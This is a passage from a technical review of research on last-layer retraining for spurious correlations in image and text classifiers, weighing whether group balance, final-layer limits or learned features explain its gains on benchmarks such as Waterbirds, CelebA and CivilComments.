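| MultiNLI | "neither", negation | 1.0% | 1.0% | 16.7% |

On Waterbirds, class balancing also balances the groups because the validation set has an even mix of backgrounds. It nearly does so on CivilComments, where the four groups each end up with between 19% and 31% of the examples. On CelebA, blond men stay rare after class balancing because 94% of the blond people are women. Class balancing changes nothing on MultiNLI, where the labels are already equally common.

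This doesn't explain the free lunch, however, because the network that the refit beat had class-balanced batches too. When LaBonte and colleagues used only the training set, without any validation data, they got these worst-group accuracies:

| Use of the training set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it for class-balanced ordinary training | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
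| 95% for training, 5% for a class-balanced refit | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

The gain is about 8 points on CelebA and 20 on CivilComments, with none on Waterbirds and a loss of 3 on MultiNLI. The claimed gain of 17 points fits another table in the same paper better, where the refit reaches 77.9% on CivilComments and 77.4% on Waterbirds. Whether the refit helps on Waterbirds therefore depends on the table. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the loss on MultiNLI occurred because the first stage of training still needed all the available data.

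They also found that the refit needed examples the backbone had not been trained on. When they refitted the final layer on the backbone's own training data, with the same class balancing, worst-group accuracy stayed within two points of the original network's on all four datasets. The features of unseen examples seemed to have some useful property that the features of seen examples lacked.

### Neural collapse and maximum margins

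Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte and Muthukumar, tried to find that property. Their initial hypothesis combined two phenomena known from other work.

One possible explanation is *neural collapse*. If training continues for long enough, the feature vectors of all training examples with the same label can converge on their mean. For waterbirds, that mean would mostly reflect the images over water, so a final layer fitted to the collapsed features would inherit the bias. Earlier research had found collapse only on training data, so held-out images of waterbirds on land should keep distinct features that a refitted layer could use.

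The other is the tendency of gradient descent to find a *maximum-margin* classifier, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Once a linear classifier separates the labels perfectly, larger weights can still reduce the logistic loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them. Their direction slowly approaches that of the classifier with the largest possible margin, known as a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). Only the examples nearest to the boundary determine this classifier. Adding a thousand more landbirds in forests would not move it unless some were among the nearest, so group sizes should matter less. Hill and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for certain data distributions, the SVM approaches the best possible worst-group accuracy as the number of examples grows.

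Together, the two phenomena would explain how refitting the last layer on skewed data could remove bias, since the features of the held-out data have not collapsed and gradient descent finds a boundary that is insensitive to the skew.

To test for collapse, Hill and colleagues tracked a standard measure during training,

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr),$$

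where $K$ is the number of labels, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around the mean of their own label, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of those means, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. The measure compares the spread within labels to the spread between them, and goes to zero under collapse. For the Waterbirds network, the two matrices would have taken up 150 GiB of memory. The researchers avoided building them by using the fact that $z^\top M z$, averaged over random vectors $z$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, equals the trace of $M$. This needed only 2.3 MiB.

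On all four datasets, $\mathcal{NC}_1$ fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off without approaching zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. There was therefore little sign of neural collapse for last-layer retraining to undo.

However, the test's feature vectors for ResNet-50 have 100,352 entries, which is $2{,}048\times49$, the size of the network's output before it averages over 49 positions in the image. The final layer receives only the 2,048 averages, which could collapse more than the full output does. $\mathcal{NC}_1$ also pools all examples of a label, so memorising the few waterbirds on land would barely change it. The test's result is therefore compatible with the observation by Kirichenko and colleagues that minority images seen in training have different features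 from new ones.

The evidence also counts against the margin hypothesis. According to theory, the gap between the direction of the weights and that of the maximum-margin classifier (the SVM) shrinks, at worst, in proportion to $\log\log t/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 lowers this expression only from 0.24 to 0.21. Hill and colleagues ran the refit for ten times the usual number of steps, and it had still not converged to the SVM. If the refit normally stops long before it reaches the SVM, the SVM's properties are unlikely to explain why the refit works.

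They also checked whether groups with a larger minimum margin in the held-out data had higher test accuracy. The correlations were around 0.28 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments and 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI. This is weaker evidence, because it rests on three training runs and the CelebA correlations aren't negligible. Zhang, one of the team, reports in a master's thesis, *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (2025), that a group's accuracy followed its average margin more closely than its minimum margin. Hill and colleagues got the same results when they repeated the collapse and margin tests on the two image datasets with a Swin Transformer, a different kind of network.

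### Varying the group ratio in each stage

After rejecting the initial hypothesis, Hill and colleagues tested whether group balance alone could explain the gains. They set the group ratio, the size of the minority groups divided by that of the majority groups, to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and varied it separately in the training data and the refitting data. They removed examples from each label to reach each ratio, keeping the labels balanced and the total amount of data in each stage constant. The ordinarily trained networks used for comparison were also trained on the data reserved for refitting the others. On Waterbirds, a network trained on 80% of the data and refitted on 20% was compared with one trained on all of it.

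The refit gave significant gains only when its data had a higher group ratio than the training data. When its data had a lower ratio, it lowered worst-group accuracy. At equal ratios, the two procedures performed about the same, most clearly on CivilComments. If refitting itself removed bias, it should have helped at equal ratios too. The two-feature example in the previous section shows the same pattern.

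Hill and colleagues summarise the results by correlating the worst-group accuracies of the refitted networks with those of the ordinarily trained ones. The correlation averages 0.93 on Waterbirds and nearly 1 on CivilComments, but only about 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.75 on CelebA, where the coefficients range from 0.35 to 0.93. The paper lists one coefficient for each group ratio in the refitting data, so each apparently measures how the two accuracies move together as the ratio in the training data changes. If so, the high values also mean that the balance of the first stage still affects the network after the refit. The comparison at equal and unequal ratios is therefore more direct evidence for the balance hypothesis than the correlations.

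On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy dropped as the ratio approached 1, so more balance was not always better. Hill and colleagues cite other work in which the best mix for that dataset over-represents the majority groups. This weakens their suggestion that DFR probably sets an upper limit for refits without group labels, since a method that found a better mix than perfect balance could outperform DFR.

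They repeated the comparison with the benchmarks' natural group ratios, this time taking the Waterbirds refitting data from the training set. Without class balancing in either stage, the refit lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation on all four datasets. On MultiNLI, ordinary training beat every version of the refit.

### Where the free lunch came from

If balance is what matters, the refit should not have beaten a network trained with equally balanced labels. Hill and colleagues attribute this result to the method of balancing, which they say had damaged that network. LaBonte and colleagues had used *upsampling*, which keeps all the data but draws the rarer labels more often. The two main alternatives are *subsetting*, which randomly discards examples of the more common labels before training starts, and *upweighting*, which multiplies the loss on the rarer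 label by the ratio of the label sizes. Upsampling and upweighting have the same effect on average. Since all three methods make the labels count equally, one might expect subsetting to have a similar effect.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that balancing classes by upsampling or upweighting can stop helping when a whole network trains for a long time. They trained a ConvNeXt-V2 image network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, both methods led to what they call a catastrophic collapse, in which worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without class balancing.

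They believe the cause is overfitting to the small group within the rarer label. CelebA has 5.7 people with other hair colours for each blond person, so upsampling shows the network each blond man 5.7 times as often as each man with another hair colour. The training set has only 1,387 blond men, so the network can memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. Stopping training early seemed to prevent the damage when the researchers tuned the stopping point well.

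Subsetting avoids the repetition but fails when the more common label contains a small minority group. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for each waterbird, so subsetting discards about 70% of the landbirds. This cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56 and lowers worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the only small group, blond men, has the rarer label. Subsetting therefore keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, which improves worst-group accuracy.

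The 2024 paper also proposes a compromise called *mixture balancing*. It discards examples of the more common label until the ratio is, for example, 2:1 or 3:1, then upsamples the less common label to balance the two. This method did best on Waterbirds (81.1%, at 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6%, at 3:1), while plain subsetting did best on CelebA (74.1%). LaBonte and colleagues chose the ratio using group labels on the validation data, but they found that using accuracy on the label with the lowest accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices.

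Better label balancing accounts for most of the free lunch on CivilComments. Ordinary training of the same type of network reached 60.2% with upsampling and 77.6% with mixture balancing, while the refit reached 80.7%. Mixture balancing therefore closes about 17 points of the 20-point gap. The remainder may not mean much, because training settings differed somewhat between the two papers. The 2023 paper by LaBonte and colleagues hints at the same explanation in its comparison with earlier methods. Class-balanced sampling with early stopping scored 78.9% on CivilComments and 76.8% on CelebA, although that method used group labels to decide when to stop.

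On Waterbirds, the large gain in the main comparison, from 81.9% to 92.6%, came from refitting on half of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. The ordinarily trained network had the same images, but mixed with thousands from the skewed training set. When refitting used only training data, there was no gain in one of the two tables and a gain of under five percentage points in the other. Hill and colleagues also attribute the success of AFR and SELF, two methods that choose or weight refitting examples without group labels, to implicit group balancing.

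A few results do not fit this view. Hill and colleagues paired each of four ways of balancing the first stage, counting no balancing as one, with each of the same four for the refit. In three combinations, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, the refit beat every ordinarily trained network by at least one standard deviation. The researchers suggest that the particular examples in the refitting data may have mattered. But there were 48 combinations across the three datasets with unequal labels, and each result averages only three runs, so a few such cases could easily arise by chance.

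### What remains of the first view

The balance hypothesis is partly consistent with the argument of Kirichenko and colleagues, because DFR was a method for improving group balance from the start. The hypothesis does conflict with the idea that refitting the final layer adds robustness beyond what the refitting data provide.

The evidence also supports much of what the first view claims about the features. Hill and colleagues found that a class-balanced refit could match the best class-balanced ordinary training even when the first stage had used an unsuitable method. On CelebA, for example, a network trained with upweighting had very poor worst-group accuracy, but a refit brought it within one standard deviation of the best ordinarily trained network. The overfitting had therefore spoiled the final layer without ruining the backbone, as the first view would predict. Similarly, when LaBonte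 and colleagues omitted class balancing from the first stage but kept it in the refit, worst-group accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every dataset.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, apply the same idea to choosing between versions of a network saved during training. They fit a group-balanced final layer to each saved version and compare the results on validation data, because picking the version with the highest worst-group accuracy before a refit can discard the best backbone. Their full method averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy, against 83.9% for the best competitor with the same access to group labels. It also changes how the backbone trains, so the selection step accounts for only part of the improvement.

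Group balance can't be the whole explanation either, because it doesn't account for the benefit of refitting on held-out data. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues got 61.9% from a class-balanced refit on examples the backbone had seen and 77.9% from one on held-out examples, although both sets had the same mix of groups. Kirichenko and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues had found similar differences. Hill and colleagues used held-out data in all their refits, so their group-ratio experiment cannot measure this benefit.

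How the groups are balanced also matters. In the same study, training the whole network with group upsampling or upweighting, which give every group equal influence on average, made worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting only the final layer is less prone to this, since the features can't change to accommodate memorised examples. But the balancing method still has an effect, as DFR with subsetting consistently beat DFR with upsampling or upweighting on CelebA.

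Hill and colleagues leave two questions open. The first is how a network learns both core and spurious features in ordinary training. Every refit depends on the network having learned both, and they say this assumption still has no substantial theoretical justification. The second is how a refit on better-balanced data shifts weight from the spurious features to the core ones. Bayes' rule gives the answer for two independent binary features, but a real final layer has to divide its weight among thousands of correlated features, many of which may carry information about both the bird and the background. Hill and colleagues hope an answer would lead to methods that improve worst-group accuracy more directly than logistic regression does.

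## The view that the learned features are the limit

A final layer can only reweight the features it receives. If a feature responds to both the bird and the background, a larger weight increases the influence of both, and if the backbone has dropped information the task needs, no weight can recover it. Several research groups argue that such flaws limit what last-layer retraining can achieve. Their arguments mostly concern networks that have learned the core feature, but perhaps in a form that a linear layer can't fully use, rather than the extreme case where the network never learns it.

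### Entangled features

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied this problem on Dominoes, a synthetic dataset in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photo. The label is the object in the photo, one of ten kinds. The digit is the spurious feature and matches the label in 95% of the training images. The digit and the photo occupy separate halves of the image, so an experimenter can replace either one without changing the other.

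Their measure, the *Core Effect Percentage* (CEP), uses such swaps. Let $f(x)$ be any output of the network, from a single feature to the final prediction. Replacing the photo with one from another image changes the output by some total absolute amount, $E_{\text{core}}(x)$. Replacing only the digit changes it by $E_{\text{spu}}(x)$. The score is the photo's average share of the two effects:

$$\text{CEP}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}(x)}{E_{\text{core}}(x)+E_{\text{spu}}(x)}\right]\times 100\%.$$

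If swapping the photo moves an output by 7 units and swapping the digit moves it by 3, the score for that image is 70%. An output that depends only on the photo scores 100%, and one that depends only on the digit scores 0%. Chew and Wang call a feature *entangled* when its score is near 50%. They report these scores for the final predictions of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50:

| Network | CEP of predictions |
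|---|---|
| Ordinary training, digits unrelated to labels | 95.6% |
| Ordinary training, skewed data | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% |
| DFR that also refits the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Attention-based pooling with a new final layer | 95.2% |

DFR closes a little under half of the gap between the skewed network and the one trained without the correlation. It does less well when measured with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction. The share of highlighting that fell on the photo rose only from 66.8% to 70.0% with DFR, but reached 95.8% with the attention-based method.

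Chew and Wang trace the problem to a step just before the final layer. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 produces 512 *feature maps*, each a small grid with one number per region of the image. *Global average pooling* then reduces each map $A_j$, with height $H$ and width $W$, to a single feature:

$$z_j=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}A_j[h,w].$$

In the skewed network, whole feature maps typically scored around 50%, but many individual positions within them scored close to 0% or 100%. One map might respond to a digit in the top half and to a truck in the bottom half. Averaging over positions combines the two responses, so a strong response to the digit and a weak one to the truck can give the same value as the reverse.

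The final layer can't undo this by looking at positions separately. Writing $A[h,w]$ for the vector of all 512 values at one position, its score is

$$w^\top z=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}w^\top A[h,w].$$

This averages the same linear score over every position in the image, so no choice of $w$ can give the photo's half more weight than the digit's.

Chew and Wang replace the fixed factor $1/HW$ with weights that depend on the image. Their attention module holds several learned *query vectors*. It compares each query with the features at every position, converts the similarities into weights, and takes a weighted average of the features. The first round adjusts the queries to the image, and the second extracts the features for the final layer. The module receives no information about position, so it can't simply learn to give the bottom half more weight. The convolutional layers stay frozen while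 the module and the final layer train on a balanced set of 1,000 images. When Chew and Wang trained the same module to predict the digit instead, the CEP fell to 6.1%, so the frozen maps evidently contained both kinds of information in separable form.

They then compared methods on six image benchmarks: Dominoes, Waterbirds, CelebA, Spawrious, SpuCo-Animals and UrbanCars. Spawrious has computer-generated photos of dogs, with the breed as the label and the background as the spurious feature. SpuCo-Animals has four kinds of animal, also with misleading backgrounds. UrbanCars has types of car, with both the background and a nearby object as spurious features. The figures are average accuracies over the minority groups, not worst-group accuracies, and every network started from random weights.

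| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | Attention-based pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| SpuCo-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

The attention module beats DFR on all six, by 1.2 to 4.0 points, which is a smaller gain than one might expect from the CEP scores. On Dominoes, the module removes nearly all of the measured dependence on the digit, but accuracy rises by only 3.4 points. The Waterbirds figures are far below those in earlier sections, mainly because these networks were not pretrained on ImageNet.

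If the explanation is right, the module should help only when the core and spurious features occupy different places. Chew and Wang tested this on coloured digits, where the spurious feature, colour, covers the same pixels as the shape. The module did about as well as DFR, as expected. The sizes of the gains on other datasets fit the explanation less well. Bird and background are clearly separate in Waterbirds, but the gain there, 1.3 points, is about the same as on CelebA, where hair and face partly overlap.

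There is also a gap in the argument from entangled features to a limit on the final layer. An earlier example had a backbone with the single output $z_1=b+3g$, where $b$ is the bird and $g$ the background, and no threshold on $z_1$ could separate the labels. Add a second output, $z_2=b+g$, and the problem disappears, because

$$3z_2-z_1=2b.$$

Both features are entangled, but a linear layer recovers the bird exactly. Last-layer retraining depends on whether any combination of the 512 features isolates the core feature, which scores for single features don't measure.

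The 81.6% score for DFR's predictions is better evidence because it covers the whole combination, but it partly reflects how well the final layer was fitted. Cancelling out the background can require large weights of opposite sign, which a penalty on weights discourages. The 1,000 images also had to cover 100 combinations of object and digit, or about ten images each. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because the attention module used the same images and had more parameters to fit. Extra capacity doesn't explain the module's advantage either, because Chew and Wang found that refitting the last convolutional layer, which involves even more parameters, did worse on SpuCo-Animals. Their evidence points to a real limit in the pooling step, not in the convolutional layers beneath it, which had learned what was needed.

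### Information in earlier layers

A network might also discard useful information on the way to its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore let the new classifier draw on every layer. They train a ResNet-50 as usual, freeze it and join the features of all its layers into one long vector. They then fit a linear layer to this vector on group-balanced data with a *group lasso* penalty,

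$$R(W)=\sum_j\lVert W_j\rVert_2,$$

where $W_j$ contains the weights that connect feature $j$ to all the labels. This penalty tends to remove all the weights of an unhelpful feature together. The researchers rank the features by $\lVert W_j\rVert_2$, keep a top fraction and fit a fresh linear layer to those, again on balanced data.

With Hameed and colleagues' method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from DFR's 86.0% to 88.6%, but on Waterbirds it fell from 92.8% to 90.9%. It also rose by 2.4 points on a set of skin-lesion images, less than the spread across DFR's five runs. The CelebA gain looks smaller against the original DFR results, in which Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% by retraining only the last layer. Hameed and colleagues also gave their own method additional tuning.

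Most of the features the researchers selected came from the later layers, which suggests that little useful information had been lost by the last layer. When they selected features on unbalanced data, more came from the early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there. Access to every layer can therefore also give the classifier more spurious features to rely on.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, fit a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer, choose the layer with the best validation accuracy, and discard everything above it. In one set of experiments, they fit the classifiers to balanced held-out data, as in DFR. In another, they fit them to the original skewed training data and use the held-out data to choose the layer and settings. The table gives worst-group accuracies. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA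 with several spurious features.

| Benchmark | Balanced data, last layer | Balanced data, best earlier layer | Skewed data, last layer | Skewed data, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 93.0% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 88.6% | 89.7% | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 76.4% | 79.6% | 20.8% | 46.0% |

With balanced data, moving to an earlier layer makes almost no difference on Waterbirds and adds about a point on CelebA. Even these small gains may be overstated, because all the held-out data was used for fitting and none was left for choosing the layer. The paper describes the layer as chosen both on the test set and on the data used for fitting, and either could favour a method with several layers to choose from. The gain on MultiCelebA is larger, at 3 points. Gains can be much larger for other kinds of shift. A ResNet's best earlier layer beat its last layer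 by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 points on photos with added noise or blur.

Earlier layers also have an advantage when balanced data are very scarce. With at most 3% of the usual amount (about 16 images on Waterbirds), they did better by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

With skewed data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rises by 26 points. Both classifiers were trained on the same images in the same proportions, so better group balance in the fitting data can't explain the gain. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer's features have become too specialised to the training set, possibly because the network memorised its minority examples.

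To test this, they compared how far training examples lie from test examples of the same group with how far they lie from one another. For group $g$ and layer $l$, the *sensitivity score* is

$$\text{sens}_l=\left|1-\frac{\text{dist}_l(\text{train}_g,\text{test}_g)}{\text{dist}_l(\text{train}_g,\text{train}_g)}\right|,$$

where $\text{dist}_l$ is the mean squared distance between pairs of feature vectors. A score of zero means that new examples are no further from the training examples than those are from each other. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups had much higher scores at the last layer than at earlier ones.

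This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that minority images seen in training have different features from new ones. It also explains why the advantage of earlier layers nearly disappears on Waterbirds and CelebA when the refit uses fresh data. On those two benchmarks, the last layer kept the information about the core feature. Its features were misleading mainly for images the network had already seen, which DFR does not use for the refit.

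### Shortcuts that survive the repair

DFR does not change the backbone, so the features contain the same information about the background after the refit as before. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, ask whether a classifier that appears repaired could still be pushed back into its old errors. They call a shortcut *readable* if a probe can predict the spurious feature from the backbone's features, and *restorable* if the classifier's existing final layer will use it again.

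None of the methods they examined changed readability much. Among birds with the same label, a linear probe could identify the background with 85.0% accuracy in an ordinarily trained Waterbirds network and 84.6% on average in the repaired networks. DFR could not have changed it, because it uses the ordinary network's backbone.

The restoration test works on the frozen features, in four steps:

1. Among examples with label $c$, find the mean feature vector for each value of the spurious feature. Before doing so, remove half of each vector's component along the direction that separates the labels. The difference between the two means, scaled to length 1, is the direction $u_c$.
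2. Drop this direction if the two groups are less than half a standard deviation apart along it, or if either has fewer than 20 examples.
3. Exaggerate each test example's own deviation from its label's mean $\mu_c$ along that direction, $h'=h+\beta\,u_c u_c^\top(h-\mu_c)$. The default $\beta=2$ triples the deviation.
4. Apply the classifier's existing final layer to $h'$ and measure the accuracy again.

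Lu and Ji applied the test to Waterbirds, CelebA, SpuCoDogs (small and large dogs, photographed indoors or outdoors), and skin-lesion images they had stamped with dates. They covered nine training methods: JTT, the four in the table below, and four adapted from machine unlearning, which tries to remove specific information from a trained network. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy before the test, then the drop in percentage points.

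| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% / 7.3 | 36.7% / 22.8 | 33.4% / 31.4 |
| Whole network trained on balanced data | 50.3% / 3.0 | 80.6% / 2.7 | 77.4% / 2.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.0% / 8.7 | 82.6% / 23.7 | 85.6% / 10.8 |
| DFR | 81.3% / 9.2 | 81.7% / 24.5 | 86.0% / 11.4 |

On CelebA, DFR and the network trained on balanced data had nearly the same worst-group accuracy before the test, but DFR then lost 24.5 points and the other network only 2.7. Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed this difference. On the date-stamped images, DFR lost even more, 31.8 points. Group DRO, which trains every layer, is about as vulnerable as DFR, so the problem can occur without a frozen backbone. The four unlearning methods generally did worse than either, with drops of 12.8 to 47.8 points.

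Some of Lu and Ji's figures call for caution. They also report how often a classifier gives minority examples the label the shortcut predicts. With two labels, every error on these examples is of this kind, so worst-group accuracy can't exceed 100% minus this rate. For DFR on Waterbirds, the rate rises from 17.2% to 55.4% under the test, which would limit worst-group accuracy to 44.6%, but the reported drop implies 72.1%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong. The figure for ordinary training on Waterbirds is also low (11.8%, against 60% to 85% in other papers), which is another reason to treat the Waterbirds results with caution.

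Random directions caused almost no drop, so the test does more than add noise. But the size of the effect also depends on the settings. On CelebA, the average drop across methods was 32.2 points at the default and 4.2 with $\beta=0.25$. It was 1.9 points when Lu and Ji removed the whole component along the label direction instead of half, so much of what the test amplifies on CelebA seems to overlap with hair colour.

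A drop under this test doesn't show that the features are beyond repair, either. For a final layer with weights $w$, the shift changes the score by

$$w^\top h'-w^\top h=\beta\,(w^\top u_c)\;u_c^\top(h-\mu_c).$$

If $w$ is orthogonal to $u_c$, the score doesn't change, even when a probe can clearly detect the background. Whether a shortcut is restorable therefore depends on the final layer as well as the backbone, and a different final layer might not use it.

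Lu and Ji showed this with one of the unlearning methods by freezing its backbone and refitting the final layer on a mixture of normal and shifted features. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy under the test rose from 34.4% to 74.8%, and accuracy on normal features rose from 70.6% to 79.2%. On CelebA, accuracy under the test rose from 46.1% to 71.1%, but accuracy on normal features fell from 81.8% to 50.6%. The SpuCoDogs result favours the view that the problem lies in the final layer. The CelebA result looks more like entanglement, where the final layer cannot stop using gender without also losing some information about hair.

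### Changing the backbone during training

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, try to correct the features while the backbone is still training. They add a penalty to the usual loss that pulls together the average features of examples with the same label but different values of the spurious feature:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert\mu(y{=}c,s{=}1)-\mu(y{=}c,s{=}0)\rVert^2}{d}.$$

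Here $C$ is the number of labels, $d$ the number of features and $\mu$ the mean feature vector of a group. For Waterbirds, the penalty would be zero if waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same average features, and likewise for landbirds. Groups with the same averages can still be distinguishable, since their features can differ in spread or shape. Unlike DFR, the method requires labels for the spurious feature of every training image.

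The researchers added the penalty to six methods (ordinary training, JTT, DFR, Group DRO and two others that need no group labels) on Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars and a CelebA task with two spurious features. The DFR results are the most relevant because they compare two backbones under the same kind of refit.

| Benchmark | DFR | DFR with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 91.4% |
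| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 80.6% | 81.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| CelebA, two spurious features | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| UrbanCars | 78.1% | 83.9% |

A better backbone can thus raise the limit on DFR's performance, by almost 6 points on UrbanCars, where two spurious features compete with the core one, but it brings no gain on Waterbirds. On four of the five benchmarks, the penalty helps ordinary training more than it helps DFR, by up to 26 points on UrbanCars, as one would expect if the penalty and the refit have partly overlapping effects. The exception is CelebA with ResNet-50, where ordinary training gains only 1.5 points.

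Deng and colleagues also froze several trained CelebA backbones and fitted new final layers to each. Layers fitted to group-balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of about 79% to 84%, whichever method had produced the backbone. Layers fitted to the skewed training data gave 36.5% to 45.4% without the penalty and 42.2% to 64.1% with it. The contrast was clearest for group DRO, whose backbone reached 86.3% with its own final layer but 40.7% with a new layer fitted to skewed data without the penalty, almost the same as the 40.0% for ordinary training. Adding the penalty raised this to 64.1%.

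Backbones with very different training histories were about equally good for a refit on balanced data, which supports Kirichenko and colleagues. The results with skewed data show that the backbone matters if someone later fits a biased final layer to it. Deng and colleagues caution that the two kinds of refit used different images and different optimizers, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of balance alone.

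The same weakness appears when the whole network continues training. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training on skewed CelebA data, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 43.7%. With the penalty, it fell from 81.9% to 63.5% on average, but results varied widely across the three runs. Group DRO ended at 42.6% without the penalty and 44.4% with it. Fine-tuning a repaired classifier on the original data is therefore not safe, whether the repair involved one layer or all of them.

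Suppressing a spurious feature in the backbone can also remove information about other features. In the DFR networks, the penalty lowered a probe's accuracy at detecting gender from 91.9% to 67.5%, so some of that information remained. It also lowered accuracy for lipstick from 87.6% to 59.4% and for black hair from 83.0% to 73.1%. A backbone that has to serve several tasks might need some of the information the penalty removes, which DFR leaves in place.

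### Refitting more than the last layer

If the features were the main problem, refitting more of the network should help. Kirichenko and colleagues found no benefit in the experiment described earlier, but they retrained the extra layers from scratch on a few hundred images, so the result may be due more to the small size of the set than to the features.

Alongside their main method, Hameed and colleagues tested a gentler change, a version of DFR that adapts only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalization layers. This changes layers throughout the backbone but not its convolutional weights. It still did worse than plain DFR, with 89.0% against 92.8% on Waterbirds and 85.5% against 86.0% on CelebA. Chew and Wang, however, saw a modest benefit from refitting the last convolutional layer on Dominoes and SpuCo-Animals. Those networks had started from random weights, so their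 features may have had more room to improve.

Which layers to adapt also depends on what has changed between the training data and the test data. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a single block of layers at a time in trained networks, using a small amount of data from the new setting. Tuning the first layers worked best for corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, while tuning the last layer worked better for spurious correlations. This makes sense if noise disrupts the early processing but leaves the later layers sound. When only the relation between background and label changes, the early processing is still correct and the final weights are wrong. Uselis and Oh's results follow the same pattern, with large gains from earlier layers on noisy photos and a negligible gain on Waterbirds.

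### Separating a bad final layer from bad features

None of these studies fully separates the two possible faults, because a refit can fall short for either reason. Let $e_{\text{skew}}$ be a backbone trained on skewed data and $e_{\text{bal}}$ one trained on balanced data. Let $A^*(e)$ be the worst-group accuracy of the best possible linear layer on backbone $e$, and $\hat A(e)$ the accuracy of the layer that a small reweighting set actually yields. The shortfall of DFR then splits into two parts:

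$$A^*(e_{\text{bal}})-\hat A(e_{\text{skew}})=\underbrace{A^*(e_{\text{bal}})-A^*(e_{\text{skew}})}_{\text{worse features}}+\underbrace{A^*(e_{\text{skew}})-\hat A(e_{\text{skew}})}_{\text{imperfect refit}}.$$

Measuring both parts would require two backbones with the same architecture and starting weights, trained on equally many images that differ only in group balance. The experimenter would refit the final layer of each on fresh balanced data, adding more until accuracy stopped rising. Any remaining gap between the two would be due to the features. As a check, the experimenter could fine-tune the whole network that was trained on imbalanced data, using the same balanced data. If fine-tuning outperformed last-layer refitting only when data were plentiful, that would also explain why refitting more layers has failed on small sets.

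On Waterbirds, existing results suggest that a network trained on skewed data learns features about as good as those of a network trained on balanced data. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained with half of the birds on each background reached 91.9%, and DFR on a backbone trained on skewed data reached 92.9%. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments used slightly different versions of the dataset and the balanced network kept its original final layer.

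Dominoes is a better test, because DFR's CEP there is 14 points below that of the network trained without the correlation, and an experimenter can pair photos with digits in any proportion. One could reserve half of the photos for the refit and increase the balanced set from 1,000 images to 20,000. If DFR's score stayed near 82%, the pooled features would be the limit. If it rose towards 95%, the problem would have been too little data for refitting the final layer.

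## When ordinary training learns the core features

Last-layer retraining can succeed only if the backbone has learned the core feature, and a network trained on skewed data can fit most of its examples without learning that feature. Whether ordinary training teaches it anyway depends on how strong the spurious correlation is, how hard the core feature is to learn, how noisy the labels are, and how the network was pretrained.

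### Strong correlations and hard features

Kirichenko and colleagues used a two-label version of Dominoes to vary both the strength of the spurious correlation and the difficulty of the core feature. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. It shows a handwritten 7 or 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). The top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

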